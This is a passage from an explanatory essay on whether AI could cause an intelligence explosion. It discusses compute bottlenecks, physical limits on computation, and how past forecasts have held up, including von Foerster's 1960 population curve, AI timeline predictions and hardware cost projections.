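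A second version gave the opposite result. Research on larger models may require larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of computing with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies didn't shift their spending towards labour. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

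Other choices of data mostly preserved the contrast. Using only observations since 2020 gave estimates of 1.49 for the first version and −0.77 for the second. However, calculating computing prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold.

The second estimate is particularly weak. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Once the calculation also controls for training computing, only the number of employees can still vary in the computing-to-labour ratio, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. But they also note that controlling for training computing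 should not have changed the first estimate's result if that estimate were correct.

### Ways round a shortage of computing

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months before these estimates, replied to Epoch AI's argument from an elasticity of 0.7 in American manufacturing, which would limit research to about six times its present speed. Forethought doubted that such figures apply to AI. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

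Forethought also argued that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments with a fixed supply of computing. If algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The sceptic can reply that the important experiments are those close to the size of the largest models. Better algorithms don't increase the number of those, because the largest models grow more capable at the same rate.

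In response, Forethought notes that over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run fewer nearly full-size experiments. If progress depended strictly on the number of these experiments, it should have slowed, but Forethought says it didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence that researchers could make progress without any growth in computing, since the larger training runs may have made some software gains possible.

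Forethought concluded that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Results at the two ends of that range differ about threefold when labour has grown 1,000 times and sixteenfold when it has grown 100,000 times (see table). If so, a shortage of computing would weaken an explosion after a few orders of magnitude, rather than prevent it. Forethought estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

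People can also be the bottleneck. If research tasks are done in sequence, and people still do work that takes up a tenth of the original time, infinitely fast AI makes the whole process only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, but it leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues list both of these shortages, along with shortages of data and of computing to run the AI researchers. Each could weaken the feedback at a different time, so removing one bottleneck may only expose another.

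### Physical ceilings

Physics sets limits that no researcher can get round. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found one on stored information. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a kilogram of matter in a litre, counting all its mass as energy, this is about 10⁴² bits. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated a tighter figure of about 2 × 10³¹ bits for such a machine. That is still 71 doublings above the 10¹⁰ bits that he gave for laptops of the time.

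Lloyd also derived a limit on speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, so it can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

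For comparison, Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for the human brain. If a one-kilogram machine runs at the higher figure, the distance to Lloyd's limit is

5.4 × 10⁵⁰ / 10¹⁶ = 5.4 × 10³⁴, or about 115 doublings

The brain estimates count arithmetic operations, which are more complex than Lloyd's elementary ones. Allowing a thousand elementary operations for each arithmetic operation would remove only ten doublings. In the example with a one-month minimum, 18 of the 115 doublings happen in the first five years, and the rest take another eight years. At a steady doubling every two years, reaching the limit would take 230 years. Lloyd's limit therefore caps the final level of computation but hardly constrains growth in the first years.

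No one is likely to reach the theoretical limit for a kilogram of matter. A machine at that limit would have to convert all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. For ordinary matter, Lloyd estimated about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which is still 80 doublings away. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the theoretical limit a thousand times lower for parallel computation, which removes 10 doublings, and a billion times lower for serial computation, which removes 30.

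Heat would limit growth sooner. Conventional chips erase information as they compute, and erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A kilowatt therefore allows at most 3.5 × 10²³ erasures a second. A machine that performed 10¹⁶ operations a second on a kilowatt, and erased only one bit each time, would be 25 doublings from this limit. If all the growth in the one-month example came from making that machine more efficient, it would reach the limit in the sixth year. Real chips would reach it sooner, because each operation erases many bits. Lloyd explains that reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle avoid this limit. But designers would have to change how computers work, and that could take a long generation.

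More machines can also increase total computation, but only as fast as their owners can acquire matter and energy. An expansion into space can't exceed the speed of light, so the volume it covers grows at most with the cube of time. Cubic growth corresponds to a growth exponent of 2/3, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. A civilization that has expanded at the speed of light for 1,000 years needs another 260 years to double the volume it covers. Ord notes that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would take a long time.

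### More computation without more intelligence

An explosion in computation may not produce an explosion in intelligence. Hutter imagines a simulated society whose computers keep getting faster. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up equally, they notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. Outside observers see them act faster but make the same decisions. If the extra computing power instead supports more inhabitants, each individual has no more of it than before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear reason why its intelligence should keep growing without limit.

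Speeding up only the inhabitants gives them more time to think about each observation. This should improve their decisions, though perhaps only up to a point, because they receive less new information for each hour of thought. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Walsh's simpler argument that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks.

Hutter considered an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed supply of computing, even if algorithms improve. This conflicts with the software-only forecasts. His main reason is that an individual with limited computing must have limited intelligence. That limit rules out unlimited growth but allows a very large increase.

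Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. It does in tic-tac-toe, where nobody can improve on perfect play. He and a colleague had defined intelligence more generally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their measure gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, though better machines could come ever closer to it. On this measure, even an infinite increase in speed would raise the score by only a finite amount. Hutter doubted that people are already near the maximum, but he couldn't rule it out. He added that among agents close to it, a tiny advantage might still decide which survive or gain power.

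## How past forecasts and past lower bounds have held up

Several of these forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened. They make different kinds of claim, and one can be wrong even if the others are right. A blow-up date comes from a curve fitted to past data. A date for human-level AI is an estimate of when researchers will solve a problem. A projection of computing power covers only how much computation a given sum will buy, and forecasters who want a lower bound usually start with this kind of projection.

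### The population curve that ended in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published their formula in *Science* in November 1960. It gives world population in year t as

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The expression in brackets reaches zero on 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

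Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that the percentage growth rate of the human population rises with its size. They reasoned that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population can protect itself better against nature. Most population models assume instead that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted the strength of the effect to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, which gave a growth exponent of 2.01 in the notation used here. The formula typically missed the data by about 7 percent, and they gave the blow-up date a margin of 5.5 years either way.

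They also checked how well earlier observers could have done with the same method. Charlemagne would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the estimates seemed to be getting more accurate.

The table compares the formula with the UN's current estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Growth rate in the formula |
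|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.8% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% |
| 2026 | 479 billion | 8.3 billion | 268% |

For three decades the formula's estimates were slightly too low. In an essay described by Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall found that the formula consistently beat conventional projections, which underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a paper entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell behind the curve around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The mathematician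 Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had it ahead in 1994. The difference is trivial because the two lines cross at about that time.

Slowing growth was a much earlier sign that population would fall below the formula's curve. Annual growth peaked at 2.28 percent in 1963, according to StatisticsTimes' *world population*, when the formula required only about 1.6 percent. In the 1970s, population grew by 20 percent, compared with 21 percent under the formula. Population stayed above the curve for almost two more decades only because of its earlier lead.

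The condition that justifies a lower bound can fail unnoticed while the bound still holds. By 1990, the formula had held as a lower bound for thirty years. But the comparison principle requires the real quantity to grow at least as fast as the model does *at the same level*. At the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, the formula gives growth of 2.8 percent a year. StatisticsTimes puts that year's increase at 93.7 million people, or less than 1.8 percent, so the condition was no longer met.

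### Why population left the curve

Birth rates fell, a possibility the authors had described. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to keep population constant, and calculated that in 1960 it would have had to halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. SciTechDaily puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 level. Women now have 2.23 children on average, according to figures from Egypt's statistics agency in El Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026).

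The agency used the UN's 2024 revision to put world population at 8.3 billion on 1 July 2026, growing at 0.83 percent a year. The United Nations expected population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (*UN projects world population to peak within this century*, 2024).

According to Birchenall, von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for permanent ones. In his example, an observer in 200 BCE who extended the population trend of the Neolithic period, when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The causes behind a curve can change just as suddenly when it is fitted to two thousand years of data as when it is fitted to twenty, even though the longer fit looks more secure.

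The formula also fails for the distant past. The authors calculated that it gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, which is many times the age of the universe.

### What the critics got right

Letters to *Science* called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and its authors defended it. Two years later, the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that events would prove the prediction unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). The critics were right that population would not become infinite. But Dorn was wrong about the speed, because the curve was more accurate than the demographers' own projections for a generation.

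One of their objections was that a human population can't double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. This is true, and Ord later described the same kind of minimum for AI. But each doubling in the formula takes about half of the remaining time, so the limit would not matter until eighteen months before the blow-up, when the formula gives 120 billion people. By then the formula had been wrong for three decades. A critic could have found a tighter limit by looking at fast-growing countries. Somalia's population grows by 3.24 percent a year, according to El Balad, and the formula implied that the whole world would grow faster than that from 1996 onwards.

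It is less clear whether the paper was a forecast at all. According to its subtitle, population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia, so the date depends on that growth continuing. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never wrote about demography again. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern asks whether he meant the paper as a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick.

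A conditional claim can still have value when its condition fails. The paper argued that past growth could not continue and that people would have to have fewer children, which they did. But as a prediction of the population in 2026, its formula was wrong by a factor of more than fifty.

### Later fits to long-run history

The predicted date was never very secure because it depends so heavily on the exact curve. In the interactive version of the model in Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?*, a slightly different exponent with a blow-up around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well.

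Population growth had already slowed when Johansen and Sornette put the critical time at 2052, give or take ten years. They dated the peak in growth to 1970 and explained the slowdown as a rounding-off of the singularity. The peak came about 80 years before their critical date, a gap of only about 4 percent of the two thousand years over which they documented acceleration. On this view, the change to a new regime has already begun.

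This may be true, but it makes the forecast hard to test. Population data can't confirm the curve's date if the curve no longer describes population. The authors expected a change of regime around mid-century but didn't say exactly what it would look like, so almost any large change in those twenty years could count as a success.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) used estimates of world economic output going back to 10,000 BCE. He added random shocks to the growth equation, so the model gives a range of possible dates for the blow-up, with a median of 2047.

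Roodman took the result as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable and that another economic explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI, though he did not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that growth can deplete, the model could also produce a collapse. He thought such predictions should not be laughed off, but recommended them as a stimulus to the imagination.

Roodman's date of 2047 hasn't arrived yet, and the economy is not obviously on course for it. With p = 2, a smooth curve that becomes infinite in 2047 would be growing by almost 5 percent a year in 2026, but the world economy has been growing by about 3 percent. This doesn't refute Roodman's model, which includes randomness and can allow for a slow period, but growth would have to start accelerating again soon. In the 1980s, population growth was similarly below the rate its curve required, and it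 never caught up.

### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of AI are harder to grade because people disagree about what would count. The table gives the position in 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky: the singularity | 2021 | Failed |
| Solomonoff: near-human problem solving in certain fields | Most likely 1995 to 2023 | Depends on the definition |
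| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open, with a disputed definition |
| Kurzweil: a machine that passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open under the terms of his bet |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Yudkowsky's forecast of 2021 is the clearest failure among the dates based on hardware. It supports Chalmers's doubts about using hardware alone to predict when AI systems will do the research, but it provides no evidence about the doublings that would follow.

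Vinge's forecast ranged from 2005 to 2030, and the early end has held up. Nobody claims that a machine with greater-than-human intelligence existed before 2005, if intelligence means more than skill at a single task like chess. His argument depends on a machine intelligent enough to take over progress from people, and that forecast remains open until the end of 2030. By a looser standard, a reader who compares AI systems with people task by task might say that he was already right, because the systems now outperform most people at many kinds of mental work.

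Solomonoff's milestone has a lower standard, and systems that solve difficult mathematical problems arguably meet it. But he also meant the milestone to mark when machines could start to replace scientists, and a system can solve problems well while still needing people to choose the problems and check the answers.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is unusual because he agreed on a test in advance. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a Turing test, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The bet's rules require three judges to interview each candidate for two hours. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and be rated at least as human as most of the human candidates.

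Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran a shorter test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, in which judges talked for five minutes to a person and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, judges chose it as the human 73 percent of the time. By that standard, Kurzweil's milestone arrived four years before he predicted. But a judge with two hours can ask many more questions. Neither version tests whether a machine can do research, so passing the Turing test matters less for an intelligence explosion than Kurzweil's choice of milestone suggests.

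He forecast a much larger change for 2045, when machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all people combined. It is too early to judge that forecast, except by checking the hardware he expected before then.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for early years that the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, could grade it long before its main dates. The group compared each measured quantity for 2025 with the scenario's figure and found that, overall, progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Its later figures for the pace of progress have been higher.

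One of the scenario's missed forecasts was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems taken from real software projects. The forecast was a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5 percent in August of that year.

At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its events would come later but in the same order. The scenario puts the superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year. The table shows the effect of stretching the whole scenario by the same factor.

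| Pace | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 80% | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| 65% | March 2028 | May 2029 |

The date in the 65 percent row is close to Kokotajlo's current median of mid-2028 for a somewhat different milestone, the Automated Coder. A shortfall of a third therefore delays the coder by about a year. This is a good record so far compared with Yudkowsky's predicted date of 2021, which failed outright, but it covers a much shorter period.

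The grade is less informative about the second column. The predictions it covers are for 2025, when people did most of the research. The scenario gets from superhuman coders to superintelligence in nine months by assuming that AI then makes research many times faster. Even if progress matched the forecast exactly until the coders arrived, the forecast could be wrong about everything after that. Stretching nine months to fourteen assumes that the takeoff will be slower than forecast by the same factor as the period before it, and nobody has evidence for that.

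The group also graded its own work, and a single average obscures its choice of measures. For example, two benchmark scores may both reflect the same improvement in programming. But because the scenario contained numbers, outsiders can repeat the grading with different weights.

### Cheap computing as a floor

Forecasters who use hardware trends have often called them the safe part of the argument. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He plotted the trend in computing power per $1,000 and expected computers as powerful as the brain to be cheap enough for ordinary robots in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a higher estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020 and 10²⁶ calculations a second by the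 mid-2040s.

A high-end graphics card is a reasonable test because it is among the cheapest sources of raw computation. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia advertises 3.35 × 10¹⁵, but that figure is for low-precision 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations.

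| How to count | Operations a second for $1,000 | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Compared with Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 5.2 × 10¹³ | About half | 190 times too low |
| Nvidia's headline figure | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 17 times higher | 6 times too low |

Moravec's projection has roughly come true. He used 1997 dollars, and $1,000 then was worth about $2,000 in 2025, enough to buy the whole card. The card just reaches his target even at 32-bit precision, though the rest of the computer costs extra. AI systems often work well with less precise arithmetic, and if those calculations count, his projection was too cautious. His figure is a passable lower bound for the 2020s.

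Kurzweil's forecast failed as a lower bound, because even by the most generous count, a card sold five years after his date fell short of it. The gap should grow, because he expected computing to improve at an increasing rate. Going from 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 would require computing power per dollar to double every nine months on average. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of about two and a half years. At that rate, counting 32-bit arithmetic, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ operations a second until the 2120s.

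The two forecasts differ mostly in how much acceleration they assumed. Moravec's depended on hardware improving at roughly its familiar pace for another two or three decades. Kurzweil's assumed that double exponential growth would continue, but actual growth was slower.

Solomonoff assumed much slower progress than either. He had the cost of computing halve every four years, for a thousandfold fall between 1985 and 2025. In 1984 a Cray X-MP supercomputer cost around $15 million and did at most 0.8 billion operations a second, or about 53 for each dollar. The 2025 card does about 52 billion for each dollar, a billion times as many. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the Cray's arithmetic was more precise and its price covered a whole machine. But even if it overstates it a hundredfold, the cost fell by thousands of times more than Solomonoff assumed, so his rate held as a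 lower bound on progress.

But Solomonoff's starting level was far too optimistic. He guessed that $10 million would buy the computing power of a brain in 1985. At the Cray's price, that sum bought about 5 × 10⁸ operations a second, around two million times less than the lower of the brain estimates that Hutter cites. His two errors nearly cancel by 2025, when he expected a brain-equivalent machine to cost $10,000. Five of the graphics cards cost about that much and come within a factor of 2 to 20 of those estimates. His curve was still never a valid lower bound, because it started much too high.

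### Computing per dollar and total computing

Kurzweil's shortfall concerns how much computing a fixed sum can buy, but the largest AI projects did not have fixed budgets. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán (2024) estimated that the computing used for the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even the lower rate multiplies computing by about a million over a decade. The amount a fixed sum buys, if it doubles every two and a half years, grows only 1.3 times a year, or 16 times over the decade. Developers made up the difference with more chips, longer training runs and much larger budgets.

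So a projection based on prices alone would have greatly underestimated the computing behind leading AI models. This supports the claim that mathematical models with a single source of growth omit important gains. The support is weaker for future growth, because spending can't outgrow the economy forever, and a budget that has already risen a thousandfold has less room to do so again.

These successes also come from years in which people did nearly all the research that improved computers. Moravec's equations change form once machines take over that research. Decades of steady hardware progress are evidence for the earlier form, which was all a forecaster needed to predict the price of computing in 2025. The later form describes conditions that had not yet occurred in those years, so the same record could have preceded either an explosion or a long slowdown.
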